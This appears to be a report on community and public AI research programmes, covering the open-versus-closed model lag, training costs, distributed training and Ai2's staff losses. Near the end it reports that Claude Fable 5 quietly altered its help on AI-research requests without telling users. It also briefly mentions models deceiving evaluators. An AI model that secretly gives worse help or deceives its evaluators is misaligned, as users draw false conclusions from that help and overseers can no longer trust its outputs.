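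Some sponsors require publication. The National Library of Norway trained many of its early models on chips that Google lent it, and its interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the only condition was to do the research openly and publish it. Google chose to support the library's researchers because of their earlier work. A company that decides which researchers get chips can have a good deal of influence without controlling what they publish.

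Projects often make separate arrangements for data they can't publish. The Norwegian library holds books and recordings that it can't publish because of copyright. It shares some of this material with particular universities for research, under agreements that limit how they can use it. It has considered releasing two models, one trained only on freely available text and another, under a stricter licence, trained on the restricted material. The first would be easier for others to reproduce, while the second might work better in Norwegian.

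The partners' skills and resources strongly influence who chooses the questions. In one Norwegian project, the library provides most of the data because the universities are more interested in machine-learning methods. The library also brings together competing companies because it is neutral. AI Singapore has worked with both Meta and Google because it wants South-East Asian languages to be better represented in every model. It held private discussions with Meta and received early access to models, and its work with Google went as far as jointly building a version of SEA-LION. Both companies could learn what users in the region needed, but AI Singapore still depended on them for the models it adapted.

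An agreement also needs to cover what happens when the project ends. A clause giving continued access, or placing a copy of the model with an independent institution, would have let the academics who lost access to Google's Baldur keep studying it without requiring Google to publish it. Such a clause would matter most for research on closed frontier models, because academics can't download a replacement.

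### Committees and the control of large projects

EleutherAI's interviewee criticised how BigScience made decisions. He said the project was "done by committee", and that people trying to guide dozens of others end up looking for compromise instead of agreement. This took a great deal of time and work.

He belongs to an organisation that chose a different system, but people in BigScience noticed similar problems. Akiki and colleagues surveyed participants at the end, and most of those who suggested changes wanted a little more direction, more funding or the chance to join earlier. They rated communication within their own groups highly and communication between groups much lower. Newcomers found the many groups and channels hard to navigate. Only 24 people answered the survey, and those who had stopped taking part were probably less likely to reply. But the organisers of BigCode, a later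 project that built models for programming, drew the same lesson and gave it more direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups.

The committees' defenders can point out that BigScience aimed to do more than train a model. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained one on existing data. The larger community also wrote the charter, at least 16 papers and a licence that restricts harmful uses, and it considered which languages to include rather than defaulting to those most common online. Nearly 70 per cent of those surveyed said they would join a follow-up project, and nobody ruled it out. BLOOM appeared about 18 months after the project began. The supercomputer's schedule limited how long the groups could argue, so slow decisions led mainly to rushed preparation and more intervention by Hugging Face.

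Particle physicists have dealt with the same problem for much longer. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* that experiments with around a thousand members adopt a hierarchy because they have to build and run a single detector that no small group could manage. Members then use its data for fairly independent research. Pre-training is similar in that someone has to be able to make quick decisions about one expensive machine, but the finished model can support hundreds of separate studies.

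USQCD, an organisation of American physicists who simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei, coordinates shared computers and software but leaves each researcher free to choose what to study. Fleming and colleagues recommend it as a model because it has lasted more than two decades while similar collaborations have disappeared. Its example suggests that an AI programme could centralise its machines without letting the people who run them decide what everyone studies. Its survival is weaker evidence for AI programmes, though, because physicists don't face rival companies that could make a simulation obsolete before it is finished.

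Community governance has therefore let volunteers influence which languages a model learns, how people test it and what they build with it. But in the projects that Linåker and colleagues studied, a core team or sponsor usually kept control of the training run. Hugging Face could overrule BigScience's groups, and SpeakLeash's members had no vote on how the founders trained Bielik.

When a project publishes its work, volunteers also have the power to leave and develop it further without the original sponsor's agreement. After most of BigScience had ended, developers added new languages to BLOOM. Members of Aya's community built a version that handles images as well as text, without the core team's active involvement. This works best for changes that cost little to make. People who disagree about a model's post-training can often train their own version, but redoing its pre-training requires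 another supercomputer.

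## Whether these programmes can build models near the frontier

A community project such as Marin can now pre-train a model with 535 billion parameters. To counterbalance the leading companies, such projects also need models nearly as capable as the companies' own, but most published estimates of the gap in ability leave out these projects' models.

Those estimates compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which come from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The estimated lag is usually a few months. Fully open models from non-profits and public bodies in turn trail the companies' open-weight models, by more than a year on many tests.

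### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

2026 estimates of how far open models lag behind the frontier range from three to ten months, because researchers use different tests and define catching up differently. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) draws on 17 benchmarks. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses one index that puts models from different years on a common scale.

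| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average on a combined index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Time taken to reach the same score on each benchmark | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time taken to overtake the first strong models for agent work | 4.8 to 6 months |
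| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Position on a combined index on 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best Chinese model, 177 for the best American one |

For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Scores on its index are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. Under this generous rule, the average lag is four months. Requiring a higher score outright raises it to six.

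Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Kimi had therefore not caught up under the strict rule and lagged by at least five months, though it could count as level under the generous rule. Over the whole period, open models were 8 points behind on average, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gain took OpenAI more than eight months, which also suggests that four months is a low estimate.

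*How far behind are open models?* measures how long open models take to match the scores of closed ones. For most benchmarks, it marks out scores at intervals of 5 percentage points and counts the time between the first closed model reaching each mark and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several marks on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each mark.

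The lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, as on public ones. Open developers may have left public test questions in their training data, or trained their models on very similar tasks. Epoch also cites evidence that open models do worse on private tests. But some of the private results probably exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which could raise the scores of its own models.

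Even for a single model, the choice of benchmarks can double the measured time to catch up. R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks after 4.3 months, but it was still 12 points short on the set that Cloutier and colleagues chose. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 in May 2025, after 8.5 months.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. Three eras are a small sample, and the latest figure depends on which closed model is used as the starting point. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus, and no open model passed GPT-5.2 for six months. Epoch's average gap was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early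 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap has grown since R1 came out. The evidence that the gap is steady or slightly wider is therefore at least as good as the evidence that it is closing.

Mozilla used data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. For closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. If a closed model can manage a 12-hour task, an open one can manage a task of about seven hours. Mozilla also estimates that the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but the other estimates do not support this forecast.

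Any figure for the lag of open models on a single day depends on the timing of releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, when it matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's chart, was about three months further behind. An American or European programme unwilling to build on Chinese models therefore starts further behind than the usual figure suggests.

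The gap also varies by task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 led a leaderboard for building web pages and almost tied with OpenAI's best model at working in a computer terminal. In professional work such as writing reports, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, enough to win about 63 per cent of comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41 per cent. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and a similar lag in hacking.

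The gap is wider for universities that can run only smaller open models. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the best open model of any size scored three points below the leader on a widely used index, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

### Why the real distance may be longer

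All these figures compare models that companies have released. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training ended, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also consider the case in which Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before releasing Fable 5. In that case, if open developers published their weights as soon as training ended, a four-month lag between releases would mean a lag of nearly eight months between finished models. Open developers also need time for testing, so the true lag is probably between four and eight months. Companies can also keep their best models private, and public indexes would not include those models.

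Open developers also learn from closed models. Cloutier and colleagues give distillation as one reason gaps close. Rivals can also learn from a released model which research directions work, even if its developer publishes nothing about its method. The lag therefore measures how fast others can follow, which may be much faster than they could advance alone. If the leading companies stopped selling access to their best models, the lag could grow even if open developers kept all their chips and staff.

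### How fully open models compare

Ettinger and colleagues tested several fully open base models against open-weight ones. Each score in the table averages a group of tests:

| Base model | Access | Maths | Code | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| Marin 32B | Fully open | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 |
| Apertus 70B | Fully open | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 |
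| K2-V2 70B, from the LLM360 project | Fully open | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Open-weight | 64.7 | 48.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open-weight | 63.2 | 41.6 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open-weight | 62.0 | 36.3 | 80.1 |

Olmo 3 comes within three points of Qwen 2.5 in maths, and K2-V2 beats it. But Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, more than a year before Olmo 3 came out. The Allen Institute also used these tests to guide Olmo's development, which may have inflated its scores. It set four other tests aside until after the release, and on those Olmo 3 trailed Qwen 2.5 by 3.5 to 18.5 points, with the largest gap in programming.

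The newest comparison covers finished models, after post-training. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe the second generation of the Swiss models and test them beside their rivals. All the models in this table answered without first writing out their reasoning:

| Test | Apertus 1.5 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
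| Hard general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.4 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 71.1 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 32.1 | 35.3 | 54.2 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 84.7 | 83.0 |

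The first three models are fully open and the others are open-weight. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and it still beats Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests in the full comparison. Llama 3.3 was already behind the best closed models when it came out, so on most of these tests Apertus is about two years or more behind the frontier. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are also small models that fit on one server. Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as Qwen3.5, so the gap with the best open-weight models is probably larger than the table shows.

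The comparison puts models designed to reason before answering at a disadvantage. K2-V2 scored low on following instructions but high on knowledge and maths, which suggests that this way of testing did not suit it. With reasoning switched on, Olmo 3.1 scored 78.8 per cent on a 2025 American mathematics competition, K2's reasoning version 74.6 and Apertus 1.5 only 21.7. Stanford HAI found that Olmo 3.1 matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, which would put it only about five months behind a leading closed model on those tests. Fully open models can therefore come fairly close to leading closed models in maths, where programs can check the answers during training, while remaining much further behind in scientific knowledge.

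Some of Apertus's gap comes from its developers' principles. They train only on openly available data, leave out text with restrictive licences, and remove pages whose owners have since asked AI developers not to use them. They also chose to cover more than 1,000 languages, which has helped the smaller Apertus 1.5, with 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues report that it trails a similar-sized Qwen model by 13 points on knowledge tests in English, but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural tests.

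Marin's 535-billion-parameter model finished pre-training too late for either comparison.

### How much of the gap is compute

A rough formula gives the number of operations needed to train a model: six for each parameter that is active and each token of training text. For Olmo 3 that means

6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10^24,

or about 1.1 trillion trillion operations. The table applies the formula to the fully open models and uses Epoch AI's estimates for the others. Epoch calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

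| Model | Access | Training operations, in trillion trillions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Fully open | 1.1 |
| Marin 535B | Fully open | 2.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, including the first version's training | Fully open | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 500 |

Training Apertus 1.5 took almost seven times as many operations as training Olmo 3, yet Olmo 3.1 beat it on 12 of the 19 tests. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150.0 the previous August, though it used only about a tenth of the training compute. A public laboratory could therefore probably build a much better model with the compute it already has, if it had better data and a better training method. However, the table leaves out the experiments needed to find such a method. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could also study models that OpenAI had already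 released.

Compute matters more to a programme that wants to lead than to one that follows, because a leader has to pay for failed experiments that a follower can avoid by copying what has worked.

### What a grant buys

In August 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) won $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year, for open models and the hardware to build them. The National Science Foundation provided $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, and the project also supports researchers at four universities (Ai2, 2025).

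By comparison, Epoch AI cites testimony from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put the company's 2026 compute bill at $50 billion. That is over 1,600 times the whole annual grant. OpenAI uses much of its compute to answer customers' questions, but about half went to research and development in 2025. If that share held in 2026, OpenAI would still spend more than 800 times the grant on compute for research.

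At $2 per chip-hour, the grant's $30 million a year would rent about 1,700 H100s. If Ai2 spent nothing on staff or experiments, one year's money would pay for the full sequence of Olmo 3 training runs about 11 times. Olmo 3's pre-training alone took about 980,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, training GPT-5, which dates from the summer of 2025, would have taken roughly 61 million chip-hours and cost $120 million, or four years of the grant. Training Grok 4, from the same summer, would have cost more than $900 million, six times the entire award.

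Arcee shows what a small organisation can do with a single large run. It trained its Trinity model on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips for 33 days:

2,048 × 33 × 24 ≈ 1.6 million chip-hours.

The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at roughly $20 million. That is more than $12 per chip-hour, six times the H100 price above. Part of the difference is that the B300 is newer and more expensive, but the $20 million probably also covers other work.

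For that money Arcee got a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. On PinchBench, a test of agent work, it scored 91.9 against 93.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the leading closed models of early 2026. It was much weaker on advanced science questions, scoring 76.3 against 89.2. Arcee publishes the weights under a standard open-source licence. Other AI models generated more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens, mostly by rewriting web pages.

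Trinity needed only about a quarter more operations than Olmo 3, yet it took 1.6 million hours on faster chips. Like Marin's newer models, Trinity is a mixture of experts, a design that saves operations but is harder to run efficiently. It contains 256 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to four of them. In early runs some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. The existing method for balancing tokens among experts made the same correction whatever the size of the imbalance. Arcee's engineers replaced it with one that makes bigger corrections for bigger imbalances, and added five other fixes at the same time because they were short of time. The final run went smoothly, but it is hard to tell which fixes were necessary.

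A richer laboratory would have tested the fixes one by one. Arcee also ended post-training early because its time on the chips ran out, and it called the result preliminary. A second $20 million run would have used up the rest of the money Arcee had raised. A grant-funded laboratory with $30 million a year could afford one such run annually, but would have only about $10 million left for everything else.

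### Training across distant sites

Public programmes often have their chips spread across several sites, as EuroHPC does with its eight supercomputers. Training one model across all the sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange information constantly.

In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. At each step, every group calculates a small change to every parameter. The groups then average their changes and update their copies before starting the next step. At two bytes per parameter, one set of changes for a model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes. Special cables inside a data centre can carry that in a moment, but a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 160 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the chips are idle 94 per cent of the time.

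Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its accumulated changes. With an exchange every 500 steps, the sites in this example would compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, which wastes about 3 per cent of their time. Compressing the changes from 16 bits per parameter to four cuts the wait to 40 seconds. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging copies that have drifted too far loses some of what each has learned.

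Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The training took about 0.06 trillion trillion operations by the formula above. The run showed that the method works over the internet, but Marin's largest run used about 40 times as many operations and GPT-5's about 1,100 times as many.

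Each site also needs enough memory for the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores the weights, the changes to them and some running averages. A model the size of Marin's largest would need 8.6 terabytes of memory at every site, which would take more than 100 H100s. Volunteers with a few gaming computers could take part only by splitting the model between them, which requires far more communication. The method suits a group of universities or national centres better.

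Five well-connected data centres could work on one model, which weakens one objection to spreading a European laboratory over several countries. But connecting them doesn't add any chips. Even if all of EuroHPC's chips in 2024 had worked together perfectly, they would have had less than 2 per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

### Which research needs a frontier model

Some questions concern abilities that only the best models have. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks of eight to 12 hours and that open models cannot yet, so anyone studying how AI agents behave on such tasks needs a closed model. Researchers also need closed models to find out whether the newest models recognise safety tests, or how much they speed up AI research. They can answer many of these questions by paying for access. They need the weights only to examine what happens inside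 the model, and they need to build a frontier model themselves only to change how it was trained.

Researchers studying training often need many comparable models more than one very good one. To find out whether a kind of text improves reasoning, for example, they train one model with it and another without it. Even a rich laboratory would not do this repeatedly at full scale, so the models are usually small. But small models often do no better than chance on maths, code and multiple-choice questions, so a helpful change can appear to make no difference.

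Ettinger and colleagues get round this by measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, even when it would have chosen another. They convert the probability into bits and divide by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose the answer is "Paris", which is five bytes long. A probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits, or two bits per byte. If a model trained on better data assigns a probability of 1 in 32, the score falls to one bit per byte. Both models might still answer incorrectly, but the second has learned more. The team used these scores from small models to choose the data for its larger ones.

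Small models can help predict abilities that improve smoothly with size, but they can't reveal a problem that appears only in very capable models, such as deliberate deception of an evaluator. They are therefore more useful for studying memorisation or the choice of training data than for proving that a frontier model is safe.

According to Ai2, outside researchers have used its models and data to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning and wording came from. None of these studies required the best model available.

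In November 2026 Ai2 released a set of models made for such work. They are meant to succeed Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on a standard knowledge test. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, all built to the same recipe, and 1,707 checkpoints. Ai2 used the four smaller models to predict the largest model's average score to within 0.3 points. Training the largest model takes about a week on 128 chips, or roughly 21,500 chip-hours, about a seventy-fifth of what Arcee's run used. A university group with one eight-chip server could pre-train the smallest in about a day.

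## Whether they keep their money, staff and independence

Eight months before Ai2 released Olmicro, Microsoft began hiring the people who had built Ai2's larger models. Ai2's $152 million award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia had more than four years left, and its other work for 2026 was fully funded. It still lost those staff, partly because of what its money was for and who controlled that money.

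### How Ai2 lost its model builders

On 12 March 2026, Ai2 announced that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reported later that month that he was joining Microsoft with three colleagues: Sophie Lebrecht, who had been Ai2's chief operating officer; Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led the OLMo project; and Ranjay Krishna, who had led work on Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text. By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined the same Microsoft team, including the core of the OLMo group, according to GeekWire. Microsoft wants more advanced models of its own so that it depends less on OpenAI.

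Ai2 described the loss of ten people, about 5 per cent of its staff of roughly 200, as "a small number of departures". But few people anywhere have run a large training project from start to finish, so the loss was greater than their share of the staff.

Noah Smith, who leads the $152 million project, stayed. Ai2 named him principal investigator when it won the award. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* called Hajishirzi the project's head, but Hajishirzi was one of four co-principal investigators, responsible for the University of Washington's part.

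Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to ask whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep pace. He and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, which puts the start of their talks around September 2025, weeks after Ai2 won the largest part of its public funding and before it released Olmo 3.

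People familiar with Ai2 told GeekWire that another reason was its main backer's preference for applied AI over costly frontier models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014 and funded it through his company, and his estate continued to do so after his death. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on his instructions. The same people said the fund was also replacing Ai2's general annual budget with money for specific proposals, and they expected future support to favour practical uses over open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategies.

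The fund would have a reasonable case for that preference. A charity can see whether software helps conservation workers, while a new language model may be weaker than one that Alibaba gives away. But Ai2's models were useful to researchers because their training data was open, and Alibaba does not release its training data.

Nobody has reported that the fund cancelled a project or told anyone at Ai2 to stop building models, but if GeekWire's sources are right, model builders left partly because they expected less support in later years. GeekWire also reported that the fund's first chief executive, Lynda Stuart, stepped down less than a year after its launch, so the fund's plans may change again.

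### Ai2 since March 2026

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive. In an interview that Ai2 published on 1 May, he called open models fundamental to its work and listed AI for scientific discovery, robotics and the environment as priorities. Ai2's AutoDiscovery system, for example, proposes and tests hypotheses about a researcher's data. A week later, the computing cluster funded by the NSF and Nvidia award came into use.

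Nathan Lambert, who led post-training for the Olmo models, also left Ai2 in mid-2026, as did Finbarr Timbers, a post-training researcher he had recruited. Clark said that Ai2's projects showed "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". But in *Farewell Ai2*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert described Olmo as influential despite being far from the frontier in performance. He never got another large post-training project started after Olmo 3, though he credited colleagues with great work in the spring.

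Ai2 planned four releases for the week of 30 November. The first was Olmicro, and the others covered agents for research and for using the web, and a model with better spatial abilities. With Olmicro, Ai2 is still pre-training language models, but on a much smaller scale than with Olmo 3. The largest Olmicro model has about a twelfth as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 and took about 2 per cent of the chip-time to pre-train.

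Small models are the right choice for the experiments that Olmicro supports, so their size alone doesn't prove that Ai2 has lost the ability to build larger ones. A better test will be whether Smith's project uses its new cluster to train a successor to Olmo 3. Ai2 has made a good argument for training one. When a company trains a model, it keeps most of its experiments secret, so other laboratories have to pay to learn the same lessons. If Ai2 publishes the data, checkpoints and failed attempts, others can still benefit from the computing after the training ends.

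### Why a lost team is hard to replace

Post-training has become harder for a small organisation to manage. Lambert discussed the change with Timbers in a podcast for his newsletter, *Interconnects*, and said that even Olmo 3's fairly simple three-stage recipe was close to the limit of what Ai2 could organise.

Several leading developers now use a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train a specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, programming or the use of software tools. A general model then attempts problems from all these fields. At each step, the relevant specialist assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training moves the general model's probabilities closer to the specialist's. The general model learns from its own attempts, including its typical mistakes, rather than only from finished examples.

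DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used about ten or more specialist models. A large company can have a different team build each one at the same time. A non-profit with a handful of post-training researchers has to build them one after another, build fewer or choose a simpler method.

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, considers people a bigger obstacle than money. Lambert quoted him in *Interconnects* in November 2026 as saying that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the rest are scattered across many start-ups. Patel also thought the staff of the Chinese company Moonshot were probably as skilled as those of the American laboratories. So skilled people can gather elsewhere, but they need an organisation that many of them want to join at once. Ai2 was one, and the departures make it harder for it to attract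 the next group.

### Trillium Labs

Lambert has since become executive director of Trillium Labs, a new and smaller non-profit for post-training research. According to Interconnects, it aims to build "the open science of frontier AI".

In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert set out the research questions he considers neglected. One is how developers give a model its personality and how that affects safety and trust. Another is how to predict the results of reinforcement learning from smaller experiments, as researchers already do for pre-training. He also wants open collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and research on how several models work together. A small group could make progress on some of these questions without a frontier model, and companies have little reason to publish their answers.

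However, Trillium faces the same difficulty as Ai2. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a lecture at Cornell University, Lambert warned that complete post-training at the frontier was quickly becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pre-training had by early 2023. If he is right, universities will no longer be able to afford post-training even when someone else provides the base model. He thought the problem could be solved with a lot of funding and commitment.

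Lambert is also a paid adviser to Arcee, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with work by human experts. He said he wanted to learn more about post-training, because open researchers had fallen behind the leading laboratories, and that he would quit if he felt unable to speak his mind. He invests only in index funds and discloses both roles, so readers can take them into account when he praises an open-weight developer. Still, the arrangement shows how hard it is to study frontier methods without help from companies.

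### What draws academics to companies

The share of new AI PhDs going to companies had risen to nearly 70 per cent by 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The figure covers only new graduates, not people who leave senior posts, as Farhadi and Hajishirzi did.

Pay attracts researchers to industry. Lambert said many people he knew had wanted to become professors but felt pressure to "conform and chase money" in industry. He did not blame them, and came close to joining a company himself, which would have been simpler for his family. His newsletter had more than 70,000 subscribers, but only about 900 paid, and its bank account had been near zero for months.

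During his job search, few companies were enthusiastic about him continuing to write. That is one person's experience, but it suggests a drawback of company jobs that salary figures don't reflect. A researcher who joins a company may lose the freedom to comment on its rivals and its own models, even if nobody there tries to change their opinions.

Computing power can matter as much as pay in recruiting researchers, and a university that can offer a raise still can't match an offer of thousands of chips. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all build models, and Microsoft could offer them far more chips than Ai2 could. Farhadi wrote that he was excited to work on something beyond what a frontier laboratory could do alone.

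People also move from companies to Ai2. Farhadi helped found Xnor.ai, an Ai2 spinoff that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million. He led machine-learning work at Apple, then returned to run Ai2. Lambert came to Ai2 from Hugging Face. He believes he and others rose quickly because more senior scientists had moved to companies that publish little, which left room for newcomers.

A non-profit can survive a steady exchange of staff, and may even benefit when people return with what they learned elsewhere. It has more trouble when a whole team leaves within a few months, because nobody remains to train the newcomers. Ai2 kept Smith and many other researchers, so it is somewhere between these two cases.

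### How funding shapes research without instructions

A sponsor can influence a research programme without ever asking for a particular result. The form of its support is often enough.

Donated compute favours projects that need a lot of computing and few people. In October 2026, a new company called National Compute planned to give the US government $100 million in computing credits for scientific research with AI. Recipients could not exchange the credits for cash, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, which cited Politico. A laboratory with $100,000 in cash and an offer of $900,000 in credits, for example, could afford to train a model with one part-time engineer but not to pay 20 people to check a data set, even if both projects cost the same in total and the second would teach researchers more.

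Computing credits make up more than 60% of the largest possible LINGUA Africa grant, but work on neglected languages depends heavily on the time of people who speak them. This form of funding, rather than scientific judgement, may lead a team to train more models and collect less speech.

A dominant donor gains influence because researchers try to anticipate what it wants. Jody Allen, the trustee of Paul Allen's trust, sits on the Ai2 board, so its leaders can learn the donor's views long before a formal decision. They might decline to propose a large model that they expect the fund to reject. There would be no record of a refusal, and outsiders would see only Ai2's growing interest in applied work.

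Company grants can favour the donor's products. In September 2026, Mozilla and Mila, the Montreal research institute, announced that they would build free software to help organisations run open models on their own machines. Mozilla provided $5 million. Hypertec, a hardware company, promised another $1 million in first-year funding for use of the software in Canada on Hypertec hardware. Such a grant brings the project early customers, but engineers will naturally first fix the faults that appear on the sponsor's machines. As a partial safeguard, Mozilla and Mila plan to publish a standard that lets users replace any part of the system with another supplier's.

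EleutherAI's early backers all stood to gain from open models. Hugging Face hosts them, and GPU rental companies earn money when people train and run them. None of these backers had to press EleutherAI to release models, since it already wanted to. EleutherAI later shifted to studying how models learn, which did less to create demand for rented chips. This is modest evidence that its backers did not control its agenda, even though they had similar interests.

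Google is one of Current AI's sponsors and can also use the open data sets and tools it helps fund. A researcher who wants to study Google's power over cloud computing may therefore not apply for a grant, expecting to be rejected. Nobody has shown that Google has influenced any of Current AI's grants. But if few such researchers apply, the programme could look impartial while funding little research into its sponsors' power.

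Short project grants favour work with a predictable end. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder, invited proposals on several problems in testing what AI models can do. It expected grants to range from $200,000 to $5 million and last six months to two years. Anyone could apply, and the funder aimed to answer within two weeks. These terms suit a researcher who has a clear idea but no established institution.

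Building a model is harder to fit into a six-month grant. Ai2 meant to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 but released it late in the year because the team had a chance to train a larger model. Lambert thinks big successes often need a year of building relationships first. With a six-month grant, the team would probably have kept to the smaller model and the earlier date.

### Dependence on Nvidia and access to Claude

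Having several sponsors protects a project less if they all depend on the same person or industry. Nvidia provided just over half of Ai2's $152 million and invested in several open-model start-ups. The charitable foundation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, supported Marin. Huang resigned in November 2026, and Lambert expected much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end because he saw it as Huang's personal bet.

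That is a forecast, and Nvidia still has a commercial reason to support customers other than the largest cloud companies. Ai2's award also has a fixed term and a public partner. The start-ups and volunteer projects are more at risk of losing support, since a new chief executive could decline to renew it.

Companies can also influence researchers they do not fund by controlling access to their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it openly passed some requests about hacking and biology to an older model. Lambert reported that it also altered the model's behaviour on AI research requests without telling users. Two days later, Anthropic began using a classifier for those requests, as it did for hacking and biology. Lambert welcomed the change but said it had not fully restored trust.

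Anthropic presented its restrictions as safety measures, and a company worried that AI will speed up its own development has a reason to limit help with that research. But when a restriction is hidden, a researcher who asks Claude to write the code for an experiment might receive a worse program and conclude that the idea failed. Staff with access to an unrestricted model could test the same idea properly. If the restriction were disclosed, the researcher could switch to another model.

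### Ways to protect a programme

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests so that it can live on the returns. It gives the most freedom, because no sponsor has to approve next year's work. If the institution spends 4 per cent of the endowment each year, it needs 25 times its annual budget:

| What it would pay for every year | Annual cost | Endowment needed |
|---|---|---|
| One full sequence of Olmo 3 training runs | $2.75 million | $69 million |
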